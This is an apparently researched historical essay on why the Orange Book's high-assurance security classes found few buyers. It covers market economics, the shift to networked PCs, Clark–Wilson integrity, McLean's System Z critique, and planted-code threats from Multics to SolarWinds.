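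Government customers often asked for more security than they bought. MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewee on SCOMP recalled requests for proposals that implied strong security requirements, which the agencies then "waived, watered down". *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the National Academies' *Computers at Risk*, examined 30 government requests for proposals from 1989. Five had no security requirements at all. Of the ten from the Defense Department, five cited official security standards, but three of those five did not specify an Orange Book class. The sample was small, but it came from the customers for whom the department had written the Orange Book.

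The committee also described how security requirements disappeared. Vendors who could not meet a requirement could object that it limited competition, as the procurement officer had when the Air Force asked for B2 and only Multics qualified. The Air Force even dropped a requirement for C2, a lower class, from one purchase of personal computers because no suitable machines were available. An agency short of money could also list security as an option that did not count when it compared bids, which vendors took as a sign that the agency was not serious about security.

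Other buyers asked for more assurance than they needed. Schaefer remembers many contracts that specified A1 for closed sites where nearly every user had clearance for nearly everything on the machine. A B1 product would have been enough, and NCSC staff argued for lower classes. One contract demanded A2, an abandoned class, so that the system would not become obsolete. These requests probably made the market look bigger than it was, because an agency that did not need A1 had little reason to insist on it when the bids came in.

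Many users also disliked the products. The access rules confused newcomers, and trusted systems had a reputation for awkward interfaces. Schaefer says he and his colleagues could not persuade the NCSC's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any product on the Evaluated Products List, including the B2 Multics system that the centre ran.

### The vicious circle

MacKenzie and Pottinger argue that high cost and weak demand reinforced each other. In their account, the process runs like this:

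1. A vendor spends heavily to build a system that it can show to be secure, and then waits years for the evaluation.
2. The product reaches the market at a high price and with older technology than its unrated competitors.
3. Agencies waive their security requirements and buy something cheaper and newer.
4. The vendor has few sales over which to spread its costs, so the price of each unit stays high or rises.
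5. The next agency has even more reason to buy something else, and the vendor has less reason to build another such system.

The fourth step matters so much because assurance costs the same whether the vendor sells one copy or a million. Formal assurance took 18 percent of LOCK's software hours. Applying that share to $23 million gives a rough hypothetical cost of $4 million.

| Cost to recover | Per unit if 30 sell | Per unit if 30,000 sell |
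|---|---|---|
| $4 million for the formal work alone | $133,000 | $133 |
| $23 million for the whole system | $767,000 | $767 |

Customers would hardly notice the price of the formal work if 30,000 of them shared it, but if only 30 did, it could determine whether they bought at all. If the price then drove away half of those 30, the remaining 15 would each have to pay $267,000.

The second row is often more realistic. Smith notes that vendors generally sold multilevel systems as separate products, which cost more and ran more slowly than their standard ones. High-assurance systems also tended to lack the programming interfaces that customers already used. Vendors could not spread the cost over their ordinary customers, who were buying a different product. A high-assurance system could run nearly as fast as a standard one, as LOCK did at about 97 percent of the speed of a comparable Unix machine,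 although it used an extra processor. But a second product line still needed its own developers, support staff and upgrades.

Export controls also reduced the number of possible customers abroad. These pressures explain why the market stayed small, but not why it was small to begin with. The same arithmetic would have worked in the vendors' favour if sales had grown quickly.

### Whether customers knew what they were refusing

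Lipner blames the shortage of high-assurance products mainly on weak demand. He writes that by 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory access control and would not use it. The remaining buyers were agencies that handled classified data and their contractors. According to the National Academies committee, businesses, individuals and agencies with only unclassified data made up most of the computer market. On these accounts, the government would have struggled to get vendors to redesign the products they sold to everyone else, even if it had never waived a requirement.

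Sales of high-assurance systems could be low even if every buyer would gladly have paid for real security, because buyers could not see which systems had it. Someone choosing between two systems can compare their speed and features in an afternoon. If one has a hidden flaw in its access controls, both will behave the same way until somebody exploits it. The buyer therefore has no reason to pay more for the sounder system, and a vendor that spends on soundness loses sales to one that spends on features.

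Much of the committee's evidence fits this argument. Buyers judged systems by speed, ease of use and features, and they accepted vendors' unsupported claims about security. Customers told vendors which security features they would like, but not that they would refuse to buy a product without them. The lack of a rating had no detectable effect on sales, even to agencies that were supposed to require one. A vendor that introduced a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same security from every vendor.

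Outside government contracting, the ratings did not solve this problem because they meant little to most customers, even though they reduced months of expert examination to a letter and a number. The committee heard of one customer who told a salesman that he did not need what the Orange Book required, and then described, in his own words, a need for mandatory access control and full auditing.

Even if buyers could not judge assurance themselves, the government could require it for them, as it did at C2. A 1987 directive required agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on multi-user systems with classified or sensitive data. The number of C2 products grew, and Lipner writes that it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation. Most vendors had submitted their standard products for C2 evaluation, so they could spread the cost over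 all their customers, as in the right-hand column of the table.

This shows that a requirement can create supply when compliance is cheap. It is weaker evidence about B2 and above, where vendors had to restructure their products and customers had to work under mandatory controls. Some customers understood assurance and still did not want it, including the NCSC's office chiefs, who knew better than almost anyone what a B2 rating meant.

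Most businesses were probably right to refuse. *MLS Introduction* (2005), an article on Smith's Cryptosmith website, points out that a company can usually recover from a leaked secret by paying for the damage, and that its managers are more likely to lose their jobs over a failed project or an overspent budget. That limits what a business will spend on secrecy. A defence ministry cannot pay to repair the damage if the secret of how to detect its stealth aircraft leaks. Defence ministries therefore had reason to pay for far more assurance, but there were too few such buyers to bring the price down.

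Demand had been weak throughout the 1980s, and by 1990 vendors had seen how poorly SCOMP and Secure Xenix sold. The Cold War was also ending, and MacKenzie and Pottinger describe how the resulting defence budget cuts led the armed forces to look for cheaper commercial products. The customers with the best reason to pay for high assurance now had less money for it.

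## The move from shared mainframes to personal computers and networks

By the 1990s, the cheaper commercial products that the armed forces wanted were increasingly networked personal computers and workstations, but the Orange Book's classes applied to standalone machines. Rothke (2001), in *The Orange Book is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria?*, argues that client-server computing, in which desktop machines request data and services from shared ones, doomed the standard. This popular explanation conflates two changes. The security problem shifted from separating the users of one machine towards controlling what passed between machines, and the market changed so that high-assurance systems had to compete with cheap machines that sold in huge numbers.

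### A computer for each user

The operating system of a time-shared mainframe had to separate people with different clearances who were sharing the same memory. If each person has their own computer, locking the room provides much of that separation. An agency can also put a Secret machine and an Unclassified one on the same desk and leave them unconnected. The Air Force had wanted multilevel security partly to avoid buying duplicate machines, so falling hardware prices reduced its potential savings.

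Ted Glaser, who chaired the 1972 Air Force panel, anticipated part of this change in an appendix to Anderson's study. He predicted that processors would become effectively "free" and that each user could have one if security required it. But he expected users to keep sharing databases and programs, so he concluded that they would still need secure systems. He imagined a group of linked machines, with one holding the files, another handling communications and others running each user's work.

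Many offices later worked roughly this way. The machine that held the files served people with different needs and clearances, so it had the same problem as the mainframe. It also relied on other computers to identify who was requesting a file, which was a new problem.

Every Air Force command the panel consulted listed networks as a requirement, but networks came last of the five main requirements in rough order of importance. The panel left network security to longer-term research. It proposed $1.9 million over six years for that research and $8 million for developing a secure shared computer.

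### Why two secure systems can make an insecure network

The panel described a network as a "supra computer system" that combined the users and data of all its member computers, even though none of them was prepared to handle the combination. Managers often overlooked the danger because the lines between the machines were encrypted, but encryption protects messages in transit and does not make the sending computer trustworthy. Anderson warned that a malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network.

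One difficulty was verifying identity across a network. If a user logs in to computer B, and B then asks computer C for a file, C has to establish that the request comes from B, that B has identified the user correctly, and that both are allowed to have the file. Checking this directly would require every computer to have fast access to a huge, constantly changing list of everyone on the network. In practice, each computer trusted the others to check their own users.

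Specialists later described another difficulty as the *cascading problem*. Suppose computer A holds Top Secret and Secret data, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. Computer B holds Secret and Confidential data, and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. The link between them carries only Secret data, which both are allowed to hold. An attack could then go as follows:

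1. The attacker defeats A's controls and relabels a Top Secret file as Secret.
2. A sends the file to B as ordinary Secret data.
3. B accepts the label, because nothing about the file looks wrong.
4. The attacker defeats B's controls and relabels the file as Confidential, so that a user with only a Confidential clearance can read it.

Officials had approved each computer for data at two adjacent levels, but the network exposed Top Secret data to people cleared only for Confidential. They would normally have required a higher evaluation class for a single computer with that range of data and clearances.

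Defeating both systems is harder than defeating one of them, but it may still be easier than defeating the single, stronger system that officials would have required. Suppose an attack on the stronger system succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and an attack on either A or B alone succeeds once in 20. If the two defences fail independently, an attacker gets through both once in 400 attempts, which is two and a half times the risk that officials would have accepted. If A and B run the same product, one flaw may open both, and the risk approaches one in 20.

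### The Trusted Network Interpretation

The National Computer Security Center (NCSC) tried to extend the Orange Book to networks in July 1987 with its *Trusted Network Interpretation*. The document ran to more than 270 pages, compared with 117 for the first edition of the Orange Book, and the NCSC planned to revise it after a trial of at least a year. The working group included Roger Schell, who had left the NCSC for Gemini Computers, a maker of high-assurance systems.

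The Trusted Network Interpretation treated a network as one large computer, with a trusted computing base divided among its parts. One machine might enforce the mandatory rules while another only kept the audit log. Designers had to show that the policies of the parts combined to form the policy of the whole network. Evaluators could also rate a part on its own, according to which of four jobs it did: mandatory access control, discretionary access control, identifying users, or auditing. The National Computer Security Center set out rules for each of the fifteen combinations of these jobs, so that designers could work out the rating of a larger component from the ratings of its parts.

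The Orange Book barely addressed some network risks, such as an attacker altering messages in transit or stopping the network from working. For these, evaluators would normally give separate grades of none, minimum, fair or good.

This approach suited a network that one organisation designed as a whole and one authority approved. Many networks instead grew by joining computers that different organisations had bought, managed and approved separately. For those, the NCSC acknowledged that an evaluation or a rating might not be practical, and that the official approving the connection would have to accept the risk without one. It supplied rules for such connections, including a procedure for spotting cascades, but a buyer could not use the Evaluated Products List to find out whether it was safe to connect an existing computer to somebody else's.

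Schaefer and several colleagues had opposed publishing the interpretation because, they argued, people knew far less about building multilevel networks than about building a single secure operating system. Specialists at an Air Force study in the late 1970s had disagreed about whether anyone could verify a system made of separately built parts, and Schaefer still considered the question unresolved in 2004. He and others also published a lightly disguised counterexample to a network design that complied with the interpretation at A1.

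The argument for publishing the interpretation was that vendors would not build trusted products without a published standard, which Schaefer accepted for operating systems. The interpretation proved usable on some products. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report, Verdix Corporation, Secure Local Area Network* (1990) applied it to a component of a local network. Schaefer's objection was stronger for networks assembled from many organisations' machines, because the NCSC was giving advice there on a problem nobody had solved.

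In 1994, Johnson and De Vilbiss were still working out how to apply the Orange Book to complex systems that changed over time and had to enforce several policies (*Use of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*). That March, specialists met in Virginia to discuss how to judge whether systems were trustworthy. According to Abrams and Toth (*A Head Start on Assurance*, 1994), they found that official guidance still assumed the computers and communications of the early 1980s. One group wanted to stop securing systems one at a time and treat security as a property of the whole computing environment. The participants agreed on much of what had gone wrong but on little about what to do next, so officials, who had been slow to update their guidance, also had no agreed replacement to adopt.

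### A rating for a computer with no network

A rating could apply only to a configuration far from ordinary use, as it did for Microsoft's Windows NT. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that in the summer of 1996 NT's C2 rating held only for standalone machines with their floppy disk drives disabled. With a working drive, anyone could start the computer from a floppy, load a different operating system and bypass NT's access controls to read the files. The ban on network connections was a greater limitation, because the rating no longer applied once an office connected its machines to share files and printers.

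The armed forces were still buying more copies of NT. Agencies wanted the product, and many seem to have been satisfied that it had any rating. This evidence also weakens Rothke's claim that networks doomed the Orange Book. The mismatch between standalone ratings and networked computers affected the lower classes too, yet the number of C2 and B1 evaluations rose sharply after 1990. Vendors would pay for a rating that did not match how customers used the product, as long as it was cheap enough and helped them sell to the government.

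### Proof tools on a disappearing machine

Vendors seeking A1 also had to write specifications and check proofs with a tool that the NCSC had endorsed, and it endorsed only three. The developers of an endorsed tool then had to convert it to run on Multics, which the centre used. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the conversion took considerable effort. Stephen Walker complained that the centre demanded this "at the same time that the world was going to stand-alone machines". He thought the work had used up the developers' energy without advancing the technology. Honeywell stopped developing Multics in the mid-1980s.

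The tools needed that energy, because on SCOMP they were often slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so the team did much of the analysis by hand. The conversions did not stop all progress, since the System Development Corporation improved its own endorsed tool and used it on Blacker, which earned an A1 rating. The requirement for an endorsed proof tool also cannot explain why vendors avoided B2 and B3, because those ratings did not require one.

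### Competing with mass-market machines

High-assurance systems were already at a disadvantage before personal computers took over. Schaefer recalls that Multics ran on hardware that was less popular than the cheaper machines from IBM and Digital Equipment, and that it was harder to use than Unix. Personal computers and workstations added to this disadvantage, because their makers could spread development costs over far more customers and bring out new models quickly. Digital Equipment's cancelled A1 product was a time-sharing system that did not support Ethernet local networks. By the time it was nearing completion, most customers had moved to workstations.

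Large sales could in principle have made assurance cheap per computer. By the mid-1990s, the Department of Defense alone had more than two million computers. LOCK's $23 million cost, spread over all of them, would have been less than $12 each. But the vendor would have had to build high assurance into the standard product that everyone bought and keep the assurance evidence up to date through every release. Mass-market vendors competed by adding features, whereas a B3 system had to keep its trusted computing base small.

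Secure Xenix had reached B2 on a personal computer, so the platform posed no technical barrier to high assurance. The change of platform weakened the market for high-assurance systems, but that market had been small even when customers still bought mainframes.

Some companies that had built high-assurance systems later left the business. Honeywell gave up control of its computer business to the French company Bull in the late 1980s, and Compaq, a maker of personal computers, bought Digital Equipment in 1998. These departures probably contributed little to the halt in new projects. Digital Equipment had cancelled its A1 product eight years before the sale, and new versions of SCOMP kept earning ratings in the 1990s.

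The timing of this move fits the halt in high-assurance evaluations better than their earlier scarcity. In 1983 shared mainframes and minicomputers were still standard for serious computing, so the move away from them cannot explain why so few vendors aimed for the top classes at the start. By 1990 a company planning a new secure time-sharing system could see its customers leaving for other machines.

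### Why networks did not bring the buyers back

Networks exposed computers to many more possible attackers, which should have increased demand for assurance. Interest in security did rise. By the later 1990s, reports described large numbers of intrusions into defence computers, and senior officials attended conferences on "information warfare". Yet MacKenzie and Pottinger saw no immediate prospect that commercial customers would demand formal verification.

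High-assurance evaluation declined partly because a buyer gained little by securing a single computer on a network. The Department of Defense had about 10,000 local networks, or roughly one for every 200 of its computers. If each of 200 computers independently has a 1 percent chance of being penetrated in a year, and one penetrated computer exposes the whole network, the chance of exposure that year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. Replacing one computer with a perfectly secure one lowers that by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Replacing 100 of them still leaves a 63 percent chance. Securing the computer that holds the shared files would help more, but it would still have to rely on the desktop machines for information about their users.

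Agencies could also avoid the problem by keeping their networks apart. The National Computer Security Center noted that it was common practice to run an entire network at one security level, with guards, clearances and procedures suited to the most sensitive data on it. A network run this way did not have to meet any of the interpretation's requirements. Commercial customers often bought firewalls and virus scanners. Schaefer dismissed these as "gadgetry", but they were much easier to buy than a new operating system, and customers could add them without replacing the products they already used.

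This left a need for high assurance mainly where data at different classification levels had to share a network or cross between networks. LOCK's mail guard and Blacker both handled such data. Blacker's developers found that the Bell–LaPadula model did not always make clear what counted as a user or a file on a network. They also considered writing a single formal policy for access control and encryption, but decided this was beyond the state of the art. Their design proof therefore left out encryption, on which the network's security also depended. Even so, Blacker showed that a network product with a narrow job and a committed customer could reach A1.

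Gemini narrowed the task in another way. Its security kernel earned an A1 rating as a component that enforced only the mandatory access rules, so a customer had to add other parts to make a complete system. Schell and two Gemini colleagues had contributed to the interpretation that allowed such ratings, and the company then benefited from it. The rating was still evidence that part of a network could reach A1. But a few specialised devices between networks could not support the mass market that the Orange Book was meant to encourage. By 2004, Schaefer could find essentially no commercial system in use that matched the Gemini kernel or the old B2 Multics.

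## Whether the criteria guarded against the wrong threats

Customers who bought firewalls instead of a new operating system may have had a different problem from the one the Orange Book addressed. The mandatory access control required from B1 upwards protects secrets. A bank has secrets too, but it worries more about employees falsifying its records. If most buyers were like the bank, the higher evaluation classes were expensive and did not address their main concern.

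Willis Ware, who chaired the Defense Science Board task force of 1970, traced the mismatch to the people who first defined the problem. In *Computer Security Policy Issues* (1987), he recalled that nobody on the task force represented commercial users. Its members deliberately copied the rules for classified paper documents so that people used to paper would feel comfortable with computers. Those rules are almost entirely about who may see a document.

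The military also planned for a different attacker, a foreign opponent with money, skill and patience. Businesses mostly faced dishonest employees who were authorised to use the system, had little technical skill and took opportunities as they arose. Ware thought much of the Defense Department was in the same position as business. The systems that handled its supplies, pay and medical care held mostly unclassified data, and in peacetime the main threat to them came from the department's own staff.

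### A fraud that breaks no rule

David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney made the best-known case for the commercial view in 1987. They argued that businesses cared most about integrity, meaning that nobody can change data improperly, and that protecting it required different mechanisms from those in the Orange Book.

Suppose a bank labels all its account files Confidential and gives its clerks Confidential clearances. One clerk decides to steal $5,000 from a customer who has not touched her account for years:

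| What the clerk does | Access | Bell–LaPadula check |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for accounts with no recent activity | Reads a Confidential file | Allowed: same level |
| Changes the customer's postal address, so that she gets no statement | Writes to a Confidential file | Allowed: same level |
| Moves $5,000 to an accomplice's account | Writes to a Confidential file | Allowed: same level |
| Checks that debits still equal credits | Reads a Confidential file | Allowed: same level |

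The clerk has neither read up nor written down, and the books balance. Discretionary controls do not help, because the clerk needs permission to change these files to make honest transfers. Under the model, even an Unclassified program could add false entries to a Confidential ledger it could not read, because writing up is allowed.

Clark and Wilson took their remedies from bookkeeping. They wanted staff to change important data only through approved programs, such as one that always records a debit and a credit together and logs who ran it. They called these changes *well-formed transactions*. They also wanted *separation of duty*, so that the clerk who entered a transfer could not approve it or change the customer's address. This prevents an employee from stealing the money alone, although two could still conspire to do it. To enforce both rules, the system has to store each permission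 as a combination of a person, a program and the data that person may change with it.

Ware pointed out that the armed forces could rely partly on security clearances when trusting users of classified systems to do their jobs properly. They had already investigated those people, whereas a shop or a bank usually had not investigated the people using its systems.

In October 1987 the NCSC co-sponsored a workshop held in response to Clark and Wilson's paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Ware wanted a commercial counterpart to the Orange Book. In the early 1990s, specialists were still discussing how to add integrity to the Orange Book itself.

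### An Unclassified reply to a Secret message

The model also caused trouble for the military users it was meant for. Suppose an officer reads a Secret message and wants to send the Unclassified reply "yes". His mail program has been reading Secret data, so it is running at the Secret level, and the "no write down" rule stops it from creating an Unclassified message. The system cannot distinguish a harmless reply from one in which a Trojan horse has hidden part of the Secret message.

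The officer could switch to the Unclassified level, but the program could not then read the original message to fill in the sender's address, the subject and the reference number, so he would have to copy them himself. Ames and Oestreicher (1978), in *Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment*, noted that this also breaks the rule, because the user still moves information from a higher level to a lower one. They thought the risk was small, since people copy little and would notice anything odd, and concluded that the system might as well copy the same small amount itself if the user agreed.

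They were describing SIGMA, a message system that the University of Southern California had developed for the armed forces. SIGMA ran a separate process for each security level, and these obeyed the rule. A further *trusted process* was exempt from it and had four jobs:

- lowering the classification of text, after the user had checked it 19 lines at a time;
- releasing outgoing messages, whose headers travelled as Unclassified;
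- passing error reports from classified processes to the Unclassified process that ran the session;
- passing down the numbers of messages that the user had selected.

For small transfers, such as a single message number, the user only had to press a special key. In a finished system, the key would have connected directly to the security kernel so that no other program could fake the keypress.

From May 1977 to September 1979, operations staff at Pacific Command headquarters in Hawaii used SIGMA for real work, handling their messages at 25 terminals. This was the Military Message Experiment, a joint project of the Navy, the Pacific Command and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The computer had no security kernel, but SIGMA restricted users as if it had one. The experiment could therefore show whether people could work under the rules, but not whether the rules would withstand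 an attack.

Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff (1982) reported the results in *Military Message Experiment*. (This Wilson was not Clark's co-author.) One early design enforced the rule strictly, with no trusted process, but users found it unacceptable that they could not use the automatic reply feature to answer at a lower level. With the trusted process added, most users found the restrictions tolerable. None minded choosing a classification before starting a message, and only a few objected to checking text before lowering its classification.

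Few users understood the security model, and many thought the confirmation keys were a needless bother. Wilson and colleagues gave three reasons: the most fully trained staff had moved to other posts, everyone worked in an area already guarded to Top Secret standards, and users assumed that computers protected classified data properly.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that designers could build an acceptable system on a security kernel. Their evidence supports this on convenience but is less reassuring on security. The keys were meant to alert users when a program moved data to a lower level, and a user who presses a key out of habit will not notice a Trojan horse. The keys still limited how much a program could leak at a time.

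According to *A Security Model for Military Message Systems*, the experiment helped lead Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean at the Naval Research Laboratory to define security in terms of what a message system does, instead of starting with the general rules of an operating system. A designer could then state directly who was allowed to downgrade a message. But nobody built a trustworthy version, so there is no evidence that this approach would have worked better in practice.

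### System Z

One of these researchers, John McLean, also questioned the value of the "Basic Security Theorem", Bell and LaPadula's proof that a system stays secure if it starts secure and every change preserves their rules. In a 1985 paper, *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, McLean reversed the rule on writing, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the altered rules. Marvin Schaefer had suggested the reversed rule and challenged him to do this. The theorem holds for almost any definition of a secure state, so proving it does not show that the definition is good.

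Two years later, McLean, in *Reasoning About Security Models*, kept Bell and LaPadula's own definition and described a system that met it but protected nothing. Write *f*(*s*) for the level of a program *s* and *f*(*o*) for the level of a file *o*. Leaving aside discretionary permissions, a state is secure if:

- *f*(*s*) ≥ *f*(*o*) whenever *s* is reading *o*;
- *f*(*o*) ≥ *f*(*s*) whenever *s* is writing to *o*.

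McLean called his example System Z. Whenever a program requests any kind of access to a file, System Z lowers every program and file to the lowest level, *L*. It then records that the program has permission and grants the request. Now *f*(*s*) = *f*(*o*) = *L* for every program and file, so both conditions reduce to *L* ≥ *L*, which is always true. Every state therefore meets the definition of secure, even though System Z would give a Top Secret war plan to an uncleared user who requested it.

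McLean's System Z shows that a system can be insecure even if each of its states is secure. A definition of security must also limit how the system moves from one state to the next, especially who can change a label. McLean pointed out that the Orange Book overstated what the Bell-LaPadula model could do by describing the rule against writing down as sufficient to stop Trojan horses from compromising information. He did not find a flaw in Multics or any other real product.

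David Bell replied in 1988 in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*. He compared his model to Newton's theory of gravitation, which leaves out a great deal and is still useful within its range. He and LaPadula had defined security by three properties and acknowledged that there were others. Anyone who objected to System Z could add *tranquility*, a rule that labels never change, or change only when someone with the authority requests it. McLean had already answered that tranquility was not in the 1976 version of the model, which included an operation that violated it. Bell found the rule in the first version, from 1973.

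Bell also argued that downgrading everything could be right. For example, forward observers might carry a computer that has to destroy its secrets if the enemy is about to capture it. The machine would overwrite every file and then relabel the empty files as Unclassified.

This example also supports McLean's argument. By Bell's account, the model leaves out the overwriting, so the proof is the same for a machine that erases its secrets and one that gives them away. An evaluator would need another way to find out which one the vendor had built. Bell was right that a simplified model can be useful, but an A1 design proof was only as good as the model behind it, and specialists disagreed about what that model included. The argument probably had little direct effect on sales, since most customers had never wanted a design proof.

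### One rating for features and assurance

The customers Clark and Wilson described could not ask for different features with the same high assurance, because each Orange Book class specified both. Suppose a bank wanted very strong evidence that its payment system enforced separation of duty, but had no use for labels. Without labels, the system could not be rated above C2. To reach B2, the vendor would have had to add mandatory controls that the bank did not want, and the criteria would still not have required evaluators to check separation of duty.

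A small device with one job, such as filtering messages between two networks, faced the same obstacle as KVM/370. If it had no individual users to identify and no files for them to own, it lacked features that even C2 required, however thoroughly its designers had analysed its code. The NCSC later introduced ratings for parts of a network, but these covered only four listed jobs.

Linking features and assurance made sense because mandatory controls are of little use if an attacker can bypass the code that enforces them, and discretionary controls, however carefully checked, do not stop a Trojan horse from using its victim's permissions. A single rating was also easy to write into a contract.

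Ware nevertheless wanted buyers to choose safeguards from a menu and decide independently how much assurance they needed. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom separated the two in their joint *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* of 1991. A vendor wrote a *security target*, which set out what the product was supposed to do and which threats it countered. Evaluators then rated the assurance from E0 to E6. A buyer could still ask for the equivalent of an Orange Book class. B3 corresponded to a standard set of functions at E5, and A1 to the same functions at E6. But a vendor could also seek E6 for a product without labels.

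ITSEC rated assurance separately from functionality, so two products with the same E-rating might protect against completely different threats. Buyers had to read the security target to tell them apart. The Common Criteria kept the separation.

Bundling does not explain why vendors accepted B1, which also required labels that most businesses did not use. Vendors were evidently willing to add unwanted features for government customers when the features were cheap. Those features came with a costly redesign only at B2 and above.

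Separating the two might not have created much demand for high assurance anyway. Ware thought businesses would need less assurance than the military as long as their main threat was the unsophisticated insider, and he expected that to be true for many years.

### The argument from planted code

Supporters of the Orange Book's approach had a strong reply to the charge that it addressed the wrong threat. Roger Schell had managed the Air Force's security kernel programme before he helped to run the NCSC, and he and Paul Karger had tested Multics together for the Air Force. They argued that a serious enemy would plant code in the system and use it later, rather than wait for a programmer to make a mistake.

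Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described how a tiger team broke into the manufacturer's computer and added a *trap door*, a hidden way past the security checks, to the master copy of the Multics operating system. The trap door took fewer than 10 instructions out of about 100,000 and worked only for someone who knew the password. The manufacturer could not find it, even after learning that it existed and how it worked, and went on to distribute it to every Multics installation. The team also deleted its own traces from the audit log.

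On another computer, an installation had written programs to keep classified and unclassified work apart. The team used an unclassified job to alter these security programs so that they secretly copied classified jobs, and used a later unclassified job to collect the copies.

Schell's case for the kernel follows from these tests:

1. An enemy can put hidden code almost anywhere in a large system, including in software that the military buys from uncleared programmers.
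2. Testing will not reveal it, because the code does nothing until it receives a signal that only the enemy knows.
3. Discretionary controls will not contain it, because it runs with the permissions of whoever uses the infected program.
4. If a small kernel enforces mandatory rules on every program, planted code outside the kernel can read secrets but cannot pass them to someone without clearance.
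5. The defenders then have to protect only the kernel from tampering, which involves far fewer people and much less code.

The fifth step depends on high assurance, since a flaw in the kernel would make the rules worthless. Schell's argument therefore justifies both the mandatory controls and the effort to verify the code behind them. But the argument has gaps, because covert channels let planted code leak data slowly, and every trusted process is another program that defenders have to protect.

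Clark and Wilson's example of the clerk also left out part of the commercial threat. If an attacker plants code in the bank's approved transfer program, the program can record false transfers under the names of two honest employees, and separation of duty fails. A bank therefore needs assurance about the programs it trusts, even if it does not need labels.

### What later attacks showed

Later events confirmed much of what Schell and Karger said about the threat. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had planted code in updates to Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. SolarWinds had distributed the planted code to its customers, as the Multics manufacturer had done. Up to 18,000 organisations installed the updates, including several US government departments, and the intruders chose a much smaller number to spy on. The US government blamed Russian intelligence.

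It is less clear that mandatory controls would have stopped the attack. The intruders took e-mail from unclassified networks that were connected to the internet. Labels would have blocked this only if the departments had treated the internet as a lower level than their own mail. Every message to an outsider would then have been a write-down that a trusted process had to handle, as in SIGMA. Network management software also needs broad access, so administrators might well have exempted it from the rules.

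Other attacks damage data without stealing it. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. It reads and writes at a single level, which Bell–LaPadula allows. The model also lets a Top Secret program read an Unclassified file, so malicious code can spread to higher levels even though secrets cannot flow down.

Kernel designers knew about this gap. Ames and Oestreicher proposed separate integrity levels for SIGMA, under which a program could change a file only if the program's integrity level was at least as high as the file's. The Orange Book did not require integrity levels.

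Phone makers eventually adopted the idea of containing untrusted programs, but without the military labels. Apple and Google designed their systems to keep each app away from other apps' private data, whatever permissions the phone's owner has. So Schell and Karger were right that systems should contain programs as well as check users, but the mass-market version had nothing like A1 assurance.

### A threat that buyers did not believe in

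Weak sales alone cannot show whether the Orange Book addressed the wrong threat or addressed a real one before buyers believed in it. In the first case, the NCSC should have rewritten the criteria. In the second, better criteria would not have helped, and the NCSC would have needed to convince buyers or make high assurance compulsory.

For banks, the criteria largely guarded against the wrong threats, at least in the 1980s. Many defence buyers had secrets that a foreign power wanted, but were not convinced that anyone was stealing them through computer flaws. Schell complained that officials who doubted the threat asked for examples of enemy agents caught in the act. The Air Force ordered an end to his kernel programme in 1976, after $8 million of successful work and with about $10 million still to spend. Money was short, but Schell says the Air Force also stopped parts that had funds. As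 the programme's manager, he was not a neutral witness.

When pressed for examples, he replied that a successful theft of data leaves the data in place. Germany and Japan kept using broken codes throughout the Second World War because they had no direct proof that anyone was reading them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an enemy is exploiting planted code, and that investigators would catch only one such operation in 20. If they find nothing, the official should lower the estimate only to 0.475 ÷ 0.975, or about 49 percent. The lack of examples was therefore weak evidence of safety. Businesses had a much better idea of their own main threat, fraud, because missing money eventually shows up in the accounts.

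In the late 1980s, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, traced an intruder to West Germany. The intruder's group had been selling material from American computers to the KGB. This confirmed that the Soviet Union would pay for what intruders found, but the group had mostly used weak passwords and known flaws, which administrators could fix easily without a new operating system. Vendors stopped launching high-assurance projects at about the same time.

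The armed forces took the danger of mixing classified and unclassified data seriously, but they could guard against it by keeping their networks separate, and they were still doing so in 2009. In Route Fifty's *Joint Forces Command shares data across security levels* (2009), an officer said that users often had to send the same message three times, once on each network. This was slow and led to mistakes, but it required only ordinary commercial computers.

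## Government policy that worked against its own criteria

Separate networks let the armed forces keep buying ordinary computers, but some of the people who had built high-assurance systems thought the government should never have settled for that. They believed the technology worked but officials had failed to require it, buy it or protect the organisation that understood it. *An Interview with Roger R. Schell* (Yost, 2012) records a detailed version of this argument. Schell had managed the Air Force's security kernel programme and helped to run the NCSC before he joined Gemini Computers, so he saw many of the decisions from the inside and later had a financial interest in some of them. David Bell, co-author of the standard security model, shared Schell's confidence in the technology and argued in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (2005) that the security principles of the 1970s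 still held.

Schell had seen a vendor badly overestimate how much security would slow a system down. Honeywell's engineers calculated that mandatory controls would make every job on Multics take four times as long, and the company did not want to add them. The Air Force invited a Honeywell vice-president to a demonstration. The company's system administrator changed his password and wrote down the new one for the vice-president, and an Air Force officer promptly printed it out. Honeywell then agreed to pay half the cost of the controls, and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid the rest. The modified system ran slightly faster than the old one because the programmers had cleaned up the code while adding the controls. But this work only added features, and rebuilding Multics so that an evaluator could trust them was a much bigger job.

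### The secure Multics that nobody built

The rebuilding was called Project Guardian, and its funding collapsed in 1976. Schell told Yost that the Pentagon officials who reviewed research budgets first called a security kernel impossible, then complained that they had not seen one running. They finally objected that a secure Multics, "even if successful, would not be useful", because they thought time-sharing wasted computers. Air Force leaders also did not want to spend their own money on a problem that the Army and Navy shared. Lipner, who worked on the programme at Mitre, adds that some senior Air Force executives expected industry to solve any problem worth solving.

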